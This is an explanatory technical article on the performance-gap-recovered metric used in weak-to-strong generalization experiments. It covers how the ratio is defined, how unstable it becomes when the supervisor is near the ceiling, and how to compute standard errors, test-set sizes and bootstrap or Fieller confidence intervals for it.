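# The performance-gap-recovered metric when the supervisor is near chance or near the student's ceiling

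## How weak-to-strong experiments are scored

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the gap between two AI models' accuracies is closed by training the more capable model on labels from the less capable one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced both this kind of experiment and the score in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and the score is still in regular use. Lang, Huang and Li report it for every method they compare in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), and Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave it to a team of AI research agents as the score to increase in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

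The experiment simulates a problem that nobody can yet study directly. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by having people rate its answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. A future model might write a million lines of code too intricate for any reviewer to follow, and its human supervisors would then give flawed labels to a system that understands the task better than they do. Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisors with a small language model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the weak model represents humans and the strong model represents the systems they may one day have to oversee.

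A student model may do better than its teacher because it has already learned a good deal about most tasks during pretraining, its general training on huge amounts of text. The weak labels may only need to show it which task to do. But the student could also learn to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, since training rewards it for doing so. The experiment measures which tendency is stronger, and by how much. It is only an analogy for people supervising future models. Small models may make different kinds of errors from people, and future models may be much better at imitating people than today's large models are at imitating small ones.

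### Three training runs

The procedure needs a dataset with known answers. Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, among others, and turned every language item into a two-way question, such as whether a proposed answer is correct. They balanced the two classes in the test sets, so the chance level, which is the score from random guessing, is 50%. The chance level depends on the task. It is close to zero in their chess puzzles, because the model has to write out the best move.

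Experimenters split each language dataset in half. They train a small pretrained model on the correct labels of one half, and this model becomes the weak supervisor. Its accuracy on a separate test set is W. The supervisor then labels the other half, usually with soft labels, which are probabilities (such as 0.8 for "correct") rather than single answers.

A larger pretrained model, the strong student, trains on those predictions without seeing the correct labels. Its test accuracy is S. A fresh copy of the same large model, the strong ceiling, trains on the correct labels. Its test accuracy, C, is an estimate of what the large model can do on the task with good supervision. In the literature, W is also commonly called "weak performance" or "weak floor", and S is called "weak-to-strong performance".

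All three accuracies, including S, are measured against the correct answers, so copying the supervisor's errors lowers the student's score. PGR can therefore be computed only for tasks where somebody already has the correct answers, and nobody would have them in the superhuman case that motivates the work.

### Reading the ratio

The definition is

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

The numerator S − W is the gain, in percentage points, and the denominator C − W is the gap. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the gain is 15 points, the gap is 30, and PGR is 0.5. This means that training on weak labels closed half the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's ceiling. Papers report this as either 0.5 or 50%.

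A PGR of 0 means that the student is exactly as accurate as its supervisor. Perfect imitation produces this value, as noted by EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models. Burns and colleagues deliberately made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that revealed the weak model's answer. The average PGR under ordinary training fell from roughly 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. But a student can also score 0 by making the same number of mistakes on different questions, so a PGR of 0 doesn't prove that the student copied its supervisor.

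A PGR of 1 means the student matches the ceiling's accuracy. PGR usually falls between 0 and 1. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Lang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter student on labels from GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The supervisor scored 64.70%, the student 77.90% and the ceiling 93.40%, for a PGR of 0.46.

Negative values mean that the student ended up worse than its supervisor, provided the ceiling is above the supervisor. The same paper has a real case on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. There the supervisor scored 64.91% and the ceiling 89.91%. A student trained with an added term that rewards confident predictions, even against the weak labels, scored only 62.22%, so its PGR was −0.11. (The same training method reached 0.61 on SciQ.)

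PGR can exceed 1 because a student can beat the training run called the "ceiling", either because that run went badly or because the student had an advantage it lacked. Burns and colleagues gave their students such an advantage, an extra round of training on unlabelled text. The extra round would have helped the ceiling too, so they retrained the ceiling with it before computing PGR.

The formula stops working when C equals W, because it then divides by zero. EleutherAI came close to this on four of its 25 datasets, where supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, and left those four out of its other results. If C falls below W, the formula still returns a number, and the number is harder to spot as wrong. This can happen through bad luck in training, or on tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones even with correct labels. The gap is then negative and the scale runs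 backwards, as a few invented cases show:

| W | S | C | Gain | Gap | PGR | Student's actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 90 | +15 | +30 | 0.5 | halfway to the ceiling |
| 80 | 79 | 78 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | worse than its supervisor |
| 80 | 76 | 78 | −4 | −2 | 2 | worse than both |
| 80 | 82 | 78 | +2 | −2 | −1 | better than both |

The top two rows have the same PGR but opposite meanings. The theoretical paper *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) treats beating the supervisor and matching a student trained on clean labels as separate benchmarks, neither of which implies the other. The student at 79% meets only one of them.

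Published PGRs can be far outside the range from 0% to 100%. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports values of 1537.5% and −1315.4% for reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. If both S and W are at least as good as guessing on a two-way choice, they can differ by at most 50 points, so a PGR of 1537.5% requires a gap of at most 3.3 points between W and the ceiling, in either direction.

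### The appeal of a relative measure

Reporting the gain alone can mislead because its size depends heavily on the supervisor's starting score. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes the same problem in a related kind of experiment, where a skill that starts lower gains more raw points for the same effort. It therefore divides each improvement by the distance between the starting score and 100%. PGR instead divides by the distance between the supervisor's score and C. That is arguably the better choice here, since some questions are beyond the large model or have doubtful answers, and no improvement in the labels would take the student to 100%.

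In the SciQ results of Lang and colleagues, dividing by the performance gap removes most of the difference between two supervisors. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the student gained 13.2 points. With a stronger supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters, which scored 83.80%, the same student gained only 4.3 points, so the weaker supervisor looks three times as good on raw gains. But the gap also shrank from 28.7 points to 9.6, so the two PGRs are nearly identical at 0.46 and 0.45.

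A common scale also lets researchers pool results across tasks. Burns and colleagues could take a median over their 22 language tasks, whose accuracies differ widely, and compare it with results on chess and reward modelling. The typical recovery was about half the gap for their largest student on the language tasks, compared with roughly a tenth on reward modelling.

PGR puts experiments on a common scale only if they use the same measure of performance. Replacing accuracy with error rate doesn't change PGR, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) writes PGR in terms of expected error, although its errors come from linear regression rather than right-or-wrong questions. EleutherAI computes PGR on ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is not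 a linear function of accuracy, so the same three models can have different PGRs on accuracy and AUC.

### Making a supervisor weaker or stronger

"Weak" describes the supervisor's general capability, and a weak supervisor may well know the task better than the student does before training. In an example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a student at 60% trains on labels from a 70% supervisor and reaches 75%. The PGR formula does not include the student's starting point. Researchers call it the zero-shot baseline when they measure it by prompting the strong model without training it on the task.

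The most common way to vary a supervisor's strength is to change its size. The models in the 2023 experiments spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Changing only the supervisor changes W but not C, which depends on the student. In the SciQ example, C was 93.40% with both supervisors.

Experimenters can also cut the supervisor's training short. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), an image-recognition study, used an old network as the supervisor and trained its final layer for a single pass through the data, which left a wide gap between it and the student. Experimenters can instead save copies of one model at several points in its training and use each copy as a separate supervisor. Longer training does not guarantee a better supervisor, so W has to be measured with a test. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), which is not a weak-to-strong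 study, saved four checkpoints of a coding model and found the one at step 320 weaker than the one at step 240.

The third method needs no supervisor model. The experimenter takes correct labels and flips some of them until their accuracy equals that of a chosen weak model. This sets the labels' accuracy exactly but gives very little control over what the student learns from them. Burns and colleagues made several label sets this way, all with the same error rate. They flipped labels at random in one set, on the longest questions in another, and on the questions that the strong ceiling was most confidently right about in another. PGR varied widely between the sets. With enough data, a student can average out random errors, because they follow no pattern it could learn, and end up well above the accuracy of its labels. Errors that follow a simple rule are easy for the student to learn along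 with the task.

Li and Cai prove a version of this for students that learn by linear regression. In their small example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest errors. Two supervisors with equal W can therefore produce students with different S. This also makes a supervisor weakened by random flips a poor substitute for a small model that reached the same accuracy on its own.

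### Noise, and the two ends of the range

W, S and C are all estimates. Each is measured on a sample of questions, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. The standard error, which is the typical size of that random error, is about 1.4 points for a model that gets 75% on 1,000 questions. Training also adds variation, because each run starts from a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. The same model trained on the same labels with another seed will score a little differently. Le and colleagues average each accuracy over three seeds before computing PGR, and two of their ratios still exceeded 1,000% in absolute value.

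*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) computed PGR for several weak models and concluded that the differences between the values offered no meaningful insight. When the supervisor is a near-peer, with accuracy close to the strong ceiling, the denominator is tiny, and ordinary noise in the three accuracies can move the ratio to almost any value. When the supervisor is near chance, only slightly more accurate than guessing, the denominator stays large, but a high PGR may owe more to what the student already knew than to the labels.

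## How test noise reaches the ratio, and how large a test set it needs

If test noise raises the student's score by one percentage point, PGR rises by 0.03 when the gap is 30 points and by 0.5 when the gap is 2 points. Errors in the supervisor's and the ceiling's scores also affect PGR, with different weights. A derivation gives all three weights, which determine how many test questions an experiment needs.

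### The error formula

Suppose the measured accuracies of the student (S), the ceiling (C) and the supervisor (W) are off by small errors e_S, e_C and e_W. Each error affects PGR = (S − W) / (C − W) differently.

- S appears only in the numerator, so its error changes PGR by e_S / (C − W).
- C appears only in the denominator. A higher ceiling makes the same gain a smaller share of the gap, and PGR changes by about −PGR × e_C / (C − W).
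- W appears in both places. A higher W takes the same amount off the gain and off the gap, and the net change is about −(1 − PGR) × e_W / (C − W).

Adding the three effects gives

error in PGR ≈ [e_S − PGR·e_C − (1 − PGR)·e_W] / (C − W).

The three weights, 1, −PGR and −(1 − PGR), add up to zero, so PGR doesn't change if an easy test set raises all three accuracies by the same amount.

This approximation, called the delta method, treats the ratio as a straight line over the range of the errors, so it is reliable only when the errors are small compared with the gap. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) works through it for the ratio of any two averages.

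The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. Squaring the expression above and averaging over many hypothetical experiments turns the errors into variances. If the three errors are independent, the cross terms average to zero, which leaves

Var(PGR) ≈ [Var(S) + PGR²·Var(C) + (1 − PGR)²·Var(W)] / (C − W)².

Noise in the student's measured accuracy counts in full at any PGR. Noise in the ceiling's accuracy counts little when PGR is near 0 and in full when PGR is near 1, and the reverse is true for the supervisor's accuracy. The variance of PGR is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the ceiling's and supervisor's accuracies, so halving the gap doubles the standard error even if the accuracies are no noisier.

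The gain and the gap are never independent, because both contain W, and an error in W partly cancels in their ratio. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a simpler variance formula for a ratio, but it assumes that the numerator and denominator are independent. In the examples below, that formula would overstate the standard error by roughly a third.

### The effect of supervisor strength

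When questions are scored right or wrong, an accuracy p measured on n independent questions has variance p(1 − p)/n (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). If the supervisor is at 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the true PGR is 0.5, the student is at 75%. With 1,000 test questions, the sum in the square brackets is then (0.1875 + 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.24) / 1,000 = 0.00027, and its square root is 0.0164. Dividing that by the gap of 0.30 gives a standard error of 0.055 for the PGR.

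The table repeats this for stronger supervisors. Only the finite test set contributes to the error, and the three models' errors are independent.

| W (%) | S (%) | Gap (points) | Change in PGR from one student answer | Standard error of PGR, 1,000 questions | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 30 | 0.003 | 0.055 | 300 |
| 70 | 80 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 590 |
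| 80 | 85 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1,900 |
| 85 | 87.5 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 6,550 |
| 88 | 89 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 36,700 |

From the top row to the bottom, the noise in the numerator falls from 1.64 points to 1.21, because accuracies near 90% vary less than accuracies near 60%. But the gap shrinks fifteenfold, so the standard error of the ratio grows elevenfold. In the bottom row, the results hardly distinguish a student that recovered nothing from one that recovered everything.

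The fourth column comes from counting answers. If the student gets one more question right, S rises by 1/n and PGR rises by 1/(n × gap). With 1,000 questions and a 2-point gap, the ceiling gets only 20 more questions right than the supervisor, so 20 student answers separate a PGR of 0 from a PGR of 1, and each one changes PGR by 0.05. An answer from the ceiling or the supervisor changes PGR by half as much in these examples, because PGR is 0.5.

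Rearranging the formula gives the last column:

n ≈ [S(1 − S) + PGR²·C(1 − C) + (1 − PGR)²·W(1 − W)] / [(target standard error)² × (C − W)²].

An experimenter can estimate the required number of questions before training the student by measuring W and C and guessing the PGR. If the three accuracies have similar variances, a PGR of 0 or 1 requires about a third more questions than a PGR of 0.5.

Burns and colleagues tested their chess models on 5,000 puzzles. With a ceiling of 90%, a test of that size would keep the standard error at or below 0.1 for gaps of at least about 6 points. With 1,000 questions, the gap would have to be at least about 14 or 15 points. Halving the target error to 0.05 quadruples every figure in the last column, so even the 60% supervisor would need 1,200 questions.

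### Using the same questions for all three models

The three errors are usually related, because experimenters normally give all three models the same test. A hard batch of questions pulls every score down together. Including the covariances, which measure how far two errors move together, adds three terms to the numerator of the variance formula:

− 2·PGR·Cov(S, C) − 2(1 − PGR)·Cov(S, W) + 2·PGR(1 − PGR)·Cov(C, W).

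When PGR is between 0 and 1, its estimate is more precise if the student tends to miss the same questions as the supervisor or the ceiling model, and less precise if those two models agree on questions where the student differs from both.

Students tend to share errors with their supervisors. Burns and colleagues found that under ordinary training the two gave the same answer on a high share of test questions, often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. On two-way questions, a student and a supervisor who both did at least as well as guessing could not agree more often than the supervisor was right if their errors were unrelated. Their errors therefore had positive covariance in those cases.

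It is easier to compute the corrected error from the individual answers than from three separate covariances. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and for each question calculate

d = s − PGR·c − (1 − PGR)·w,

where s, c and w are the scores of the student, the ceiling and the supervisor on that question. The standard error of PGR is the standard deviation of d, divided by √n and by the gap. If all three models are right, or all three are wrong, d is 0. Only the questions on which the models differ add any noise. For a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, d would be 0 on every question and the standard error would be zero.

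Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on the same questions is about equal to the variance of one model's score on many tests. For two models of similar accuracy, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. If every pair of models in the bottom row of the table had that correlation, the standard error would fall from 0.61 to 0.43 and the required test set from 36,700 questions to about 18,400, which is still very large. The rule can't hold for models that are far apart in accuracy, since a model at 60% and a model at 90% must differ on at least 30% of the questions.

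Related questions can make the error larger than the formula p(1 − p)/n implies, because the formula assumes that every question is drawn independently. Many tests include several questions about one passage, and Burns and colleagues also turned each multiple-choice question into several two-way items, one for each answer they kept. Miller recommends treating such a group as a cluster and measured the effect on real model results. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gives, while on another reading test it was 1.1 times as large. When the standard error is three times as large, a test needs nine times as many questions for the same precision, if the extra questions come in the same kind of groups. The correction for PGR is to add up d within each group before calculating the spread.

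### Seeds, and a ceiling trained only once

A larger test set reduces only the error from the choice of questions, not the error from the seeds of the three training runs. Wang calls variation from the sample of questions data noise, and variation between answers to the same question prediction noise. Training seeds and random sampling of a model's written answers are both sources of prediction noise.

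Repeating a run with new seeds on the same test set does not reveal the data noise. Wang gives the example of one model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another that gets 52. Even if each model gave the same answers on every run, the two-question lead would be weak evidence that the second model is better, because another 100 questions could easily change either score by five.

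The scatter between seeds also comes partly from the test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), identically configured networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and some seeds scored above 95%. But when networks from one series of long training runs were tested on two separate sets of data, the network that did best on the first set was no better than average on the second. The seeds had changed which questions each network got right far more than they had changed its quality. For a single run, p(1 − p)/n already covers this kind of scatter, so adding the whole variance between seeds would count it twice. Only real differences in quality between runs need a further term.

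If a model's true accuracy varies between seeds, averaging over new seeds reduces the error only for the model that is retrained. Suppose that the gap is 10 points, PGR is 0.5, the test set is large enough to make its noise negligible, and the true accuracy of each of the three models varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The student then contributes an error of 0.10 to PGR, and the ceiling and the supervisor contribute 0.05 each. If these errors are independent, they combine to 0.12. Averaging ten student runs reduces the total to 0.08, but no number of student runs can bring it below 0.07 while the ceiling and the supervisor come from one run each. With a 2-point gap, that minimum rises to 0.35.

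The error in a ceiling trained only once is particularly easy to overlook because it is the same in every repetition. If that run went badly, C is too low and PGR is too high for every student that beat its supervisor, however closely the repetitions agree.

The supervisor's seed is more complicated, since a better supervisor also provides better labels. If PGR is the same for all supervisor seeds, S rises by 1 − PGR points for each point that W rises, which cancels the effect of W in the formula. This happens only if the experimenter trains a new student on each new supervisor's labels. Combining a new supervisor's W with the old student's S would exaggerate the error.

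### A published error bar

In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a student of about 7 billion parameters on labels from several smaller models and tested it on 1,000 SciQ items. They ran each weak-to-strong experiment with three seeds and reported accuracy and PGR as the average plus or minus the standard deviation.

With Pythia-1.4B as the supervisor, the student's accuracy was 0.775 ± 0.009 and its PGR was 0.421 ± 0.042. The supervisor's accuracy (0.685) and the ceiling's (0.898) are reported without errors. The gap between them is 0.213, and 0.009 / 0.213 is 0.042, so the error on PGR is just the student's spread between seeds divided by a fixed gap. The same division gives values close to the published PGR errors for the other four supervisors.

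That leaves out any noise in W and C, and the data noise in all three accuracies. For single runs on 1,000 questions, the formula for independent errors gives a standard error of 0.076 from the test set alone, nearly twice the published figure. Sharing test questions would lower this by an amount that depends on how often the three models agreed. The published ± also describes how much single runs differ. If seeds were the only source of error, the standard error of the three-run average would be 0.042/√3, or about 0.024.

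Treating the gap C − W as fixed does less harm when comparing two training methods that share a supervisor and a ceiling. The difference between their PGRs is (S₁ − S₂) / (C − W), so W does not appear in the numerator. For the Pythia supervisor, adding a confidence term to the training raised the student's accuracy from 0.775 to 0.793 and its PGR from 0.421 to 0.507. An error in W or C would change the size of that difference, but not its sign unless the error reversed the sign of the gap.

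In the same paper's second task, which has smaller gaps, the models extract details such as times and restaurant names from spoken requests. Cui and colleagues score it with an F1 measure that gives partial credit. With OPT-1.3B as supervisor and the added confidence term, the student scored 0.696 ± 0.009, the same spread as in the Pythia example. The gap was only 0.083, and PGR was 0.367 ± 0.103. Without the added term, the student's scores varied much more, at 0.660 ± 0.059, and PGR was −0.066 ± 0.715. A spread that wide is hard to attribute to the test questions and suggests that the runs really differed in quality.

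### Why the ratio can take extreme values

The standard error describes typical errors well only if measured PGRs are roughly normally distributed. They are not when the gap is small, a problem Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, attributes to dividing by a number that may be close to zero.

The bottom row of the table shows that a small error is enough. The true accuracies are 88% for the supervisor, 89% for the student and 90% for the ceiling. Suppose the first two are measured perfectly, but the ceiling answers 18 fewer of the 1,000 questions correctly than expected and scores 88.2%. The gap is then 0.2 points and PGR is 5. If the ceiling answers 21 fewer correctly, the gap is −0.1 points and PGR is −10. Shortfalls of this size are about two standard errors of C, so they are unusual but not extremely rare.

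Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, derives the distribution of a ratio whose numerator and denominator both have normal errors. One factor in it is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails fall off so slowly that it has no mean or variance. Cedilnik, Košmelj and Blejec (2004), in *The Distribution of the Ratio of Jointly Normal Variables*, show that the ratio has the same kind of tails when the numerator and denominator are correlated, as the gain and the gap are. The 0.61 in the table is therefore the spread that PGR would have if the ratio were linear in the gain and the gap. It is not the standard deviation of PGR, which does not exist under normal errors.

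In practice the extreme tails may be too remote to matter. Marsaglia's rule treats a ratio as approximately normal if the denominator is more than four standard errors from zero and the numerator, after rescaling, is not too large. In the table, with independent errors, the gap is 16.5 standard errors from zero for the supervisor at 60%, 6.3 at 80%, 3.4 at 85% and 1.4 at 88%, so the last two rows fail the condition on the denominator. With the supervisor at 88%, about 8% of experiments would measure the ceiling as worse than the supervisor. Nearly one in five would produce a PGR more than 1.96 calculated standard errors from the true value, compared with one in twenty under a normal distribution. Intervals for such cases need a method that allows for a gap of zero.

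Averaging many PGRs may not reduce the noise. Franz points out that the mean of any number of independent Cauchy values is exactly as variable as a single one. A PGR with a small but nonzero true gap is less extreme, but one near-zero measured gap can still dominate an average over seeds or tasks. Averaging the accuracies before computing a single PGR avoids this if the averaged gap is well away from zero. For a summary over several tasks, the median, which Burns and colleagues used, is much less sensitive to one extreme PGR than the mean is.

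## Putting a confidence interval on the ratio

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments. For PGR, experimenters can compute a symmetric interval, bootstrap one, or use Fieller's method. The three methods give similar intervals when the gap is large compared with its noise, and very different ones when it is small.

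Two cases from the previous section's table show the difference. Both have 1,000 test questions, independent errors and a ceiling of 90%. In the wide-gap case the supervisor scores 60% and the student 75%. In the narrow-gap case they score 88% and 89%. The measured PGR is 0.5 in both.

### The symmetric interval

The quickest procedure has two steps:

1. Calculate the standard error of PGR, either from the error formula or from the individual answers.
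2. Multiply it by 1.96, then add the result to the measured PGR and subtract it.

The factor is 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution is within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. In the wide-gap case the standard error is 0.055 and the interval is 0.39 to 0.61. In the narrow-gap case the standard error is 0.61 and the interval is −0.69 to 1.69. Even this very wide interval is too narrow, because it excludes a PGR of 2, which a direct test below shows is compatible with the three accuracies.

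The symmetric interval also needs a reasonably large test set. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained a model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wang, however, accepts the approximation above about 100 questions. The disagreement hardly matters for PGR, because a test of 100 questions is too small to measure most gaps.

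### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulated repetitions of the experiment:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling on that same draw.
3. Calculate W, S and C, and then PGR.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting PGRs.

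Using the same bootstrap draw for all three models preserves the overlap in their errors. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) also shares draws when it compares models, and uses 10,000 of them. *Reconstruction* (2026), which bootstraps a different ratio, gives about 1,000 draws as the usual textbook minimum for percentile intervals and notes that many analyses use 2,000. Bootstrapping PGR takes very little compute because the models have already answered every question.

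*Reconstruction* also recalculates its ratio in every draw instead of dividing the ends of two separate intervals, which is valid but gives a wider interval than necessary. In the wide-gap case, the 95% intervals are about 11 to 19 points for the gain and 26 to 34 points for the gap. Dividing the extremes gives a PGR between 0.33 and 0.72, twice as wide as the symmetric interval. Even so, *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) proves that the guarantee is only 90%, because either of the two intervals may miss.

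Resampling only the questions leaves out the noise from training. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) does this after averaging three seeds, and states that its intervals do not cover differences between training runs. Leaving out this noise can change a conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long-term records of people and households, calculated the interval for one effect with and without resampling its five seeds. With the seeds averaged, the effect was 0.0037 with an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. With the seeds resampled as well, the interval ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and the paper reported no effect.

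A PGR bootstrap can account for variation across seeds by resampling the trained models before resampling the questions. Ceiling models can be drawn independently, but each student has to stay with the supervisor whose labels it learned from, so the bootstrap draws a supervisor first and then one of its students.

The bootstrap works poorly with very few runs. For the mean of three runs, it understates the standard error by about 18% on average, because three runs show less spread around their own mean than around the true one. With ten runs the shortfall is about 5%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found the same pattern in scores pooled over many tasks, where bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow and those from about ten were good. If the ceiling was trained only once, the interval leaves out its seed noise, because every draw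 contains the same run.

A small gap causes a worse problem. In the narrow-gap case, the measured gap is negative in about 8% of draws and nearly zero in others, so the percentile interval is roughly −3.5 to 4.5. The interval is finite only because the procedure discards the most extreme 5% of draws, whatever their size. Von Luxburg and Franz conclude for this reason that bootstrapping a ratio directly is "not an option". Their conclusion is correct for narrow gaps but too strict for wide ones, where the bootstrap does well.

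Bootstrap intervals are also unreliable on small test sets. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using them for tests of fewer than 100 items, and Bowyer and colleagues found that they covered the true value too rarely even for simple accuracies. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals, which start from a neutral assumption about the possible results and update it with the data. Their method for the F1 score would also work for PGR. One would count how often each of the eight right-or-wrong patterns of the three models occurs, simulate plausible true frequencies for the patterns, and calculate PGR from each simulation. Percentiles of those PGRs, like those from the bootstrap, are always finite, so although this method handles small test sets, it doesn't solve the problem of a small gap.

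### Fieller's method

Fieller's method, which he developed between the 1930s and the 1950s, avoids the division. The experimenter tests whether the data are compatible with each possible value of PGR and keeps the values that pass.

Call the value under test r. If the true PGR is r, then S − W = r(C − W), and moving everything to one side gives

S − (1 − r)W − rC = 0.

The left side is a linear contrast, a weighted sum of the three accuracies whose weights add up to zero. A student with a PGR of r should score (1 − r)W + rC, which is r of the way from the supervisor to the ceiling. The contrast is the difference between the student's measured accuracy and that target.

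With independent errors, the variance of the contrast is

Var(S) + (1 − r)²·Var(W) + r²·Var(C).

The value r is in the 95% interval if the contrast is no more than 1.96 of its standard errors from zero.

In the wide-gap case, the target for a PGR of 0.6 is 78%. The standard error of the contrast is 1.6 points, and the student is 3 points, or about 1.9 standard errors, below the target, so 0.6 is just inside the interval. For a PGR of 0.65, the target is 79.5% and the student is 2.8 standard errors below it, so 0.65 is outside. The exact limits are 0.389 and 0.605.

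In the narrow-gap case, the 95% interval is the whole number line, because no value of r puts the student more than 1.43 standard errors from the target. The distance is 0.70 standard errors for a PGR of 0 and 0.73 for a PGR of 1. A PGR of 10 has an impossible target of 108%, yet the student is only 1.43 standard errors from it, because multiplying the noise in W and C by 9 and 10 makes the target very uncertain. If the true gap were 0.2 points instead of 2, a PGR of 10 would require only a 2-point gain.

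| W (%) | S (%) | Gap in standard errors | Symmetric interval | Fieller interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 16.5 | 0.393 to 0.607 | 0.389 to 0.605 |
| 80 | 85 | 6.3 | 0.230 to 0.770 | 0.201 to 0.770 |
| 85 | 87.5 | 3.4 | −0.002 to 1.002 | −0.160 to 1.073 |
| 88 | 89 | 1.4 | −0.687 to 1.687 | every number |

Von Luxburg and Franz prove that Fieller's intervals have exactly the stated coverage if the errors are normal. At the true value of r, the contrast is a weighted sum of averages with mean zero, so it passes the test 95% of the time, regardless of the size of the gap.

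The other two procedures approximate this one. The test gives the symmetric interval if its standard error is calculated once, at the measured PGR, and reused for every r. The percentile bootstrap gives nearly the same limits as Fieller's method as long as the gap is positive in almost every draw, because PGR is then below r exactly when the contrast is below zero. This equivalence fails in draws where the gap is negative. Consistent with this, *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) proves that the bootstrap interval reaches its nominal coverage as the denominator grows without bound relative to its noise. In the paper's simulations with denominators close to zero, the symmetric and bootstrap intervals still differed in coverage with a few thousand observations.

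### Paired and clustered questions

Fieller's method needs no extra theory when all three models answer the same questions. The contrast is the average of s − (1 − r)w − rc over the n questions, which is d from the previous section with r in place of PGR. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the per-question values divided by √n.

Miller recommends bootstrapping only for complicated estimators or sampling schemes and considers it unnecessary for ordinary averages. PGR is a complicated estimator, but the contrast is an ordinary average, so Miller's formulas apply directly to the contrast.

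There is no need to try every r by hand. Calculate the variances of the gain and the gap, and the covariance between them, from the question-level differences s − w and c − w. (Divide each by n, since the gain and the gap are averages.) With q = 1.96, define

- A = gap² − q²·Var(gap)
- B = gain·gap − q²·Cov(gain, gap)
- D = gain² − q²·Var(gain)

If A is positive, the two limits are (B ± √(B² − A·D)) / A. If A is negative or zero, the gap is not significantly different from zero and the interval is unbounded.

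Pairing reduces the standard error, though not always enough to give a useful interval. Suppose each pair of models in the narrow-gap case has a correlation of 0.5, in line with Wang's rule of thumb. The gap is then 2.02 standard errors from zero instead of 1.43, and the Fieller interval becomes finite but still runs from −3.7 to 3.4.

Related questions need one more change. Miller's formula for clustered, paired questions carries over with the contrast in place of the difference between two models:

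1. Subtract the overall average of the contrast from its value on each question.
2. Add up the results within each cluster, such as all questions about one passage.
3. Square the cluster totals, add them up, take the square root and divide by the number of questions.

The correction can be large in tests that don't look clustered at first. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages. Miller found that one model's clustered standard error on MGSM was nearly twice the simple one (1.62 points against 0.86).

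The equivalent step in a bootstrap is to resample whole clusters. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared 1,200 pairs of research proposals in 200 groups of six, and resampling whole groups made its intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single pairs. A hierarchical bootstrap resamples clusters and then resamples questions within each one, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the more conservative of the two methods. It suits a test where the questions on each passage are a sample of many that could have been written.

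*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, recommends another option, which is to fit explicit statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and split the total variance into its sources. This could separate the variance due to seeds, clusters and questions in one analysis. An experimenter would still have to compute W, S and C from the fitted model, and the ratio would be just as unstable when the gap is small.

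### When the interval is unbounded

When a Fieller interval covers the whole number line, the data rule out no value of PGR. This is a valid result, though it can look like a failed calculation. The experiment may still have measured the accuracies quite well. In the narrow-gap case, the student's accuracy of 89% is known to within about 2 points, but the experiment can't determine what share of the gap the student recovered because it can't establish that there is a gap.

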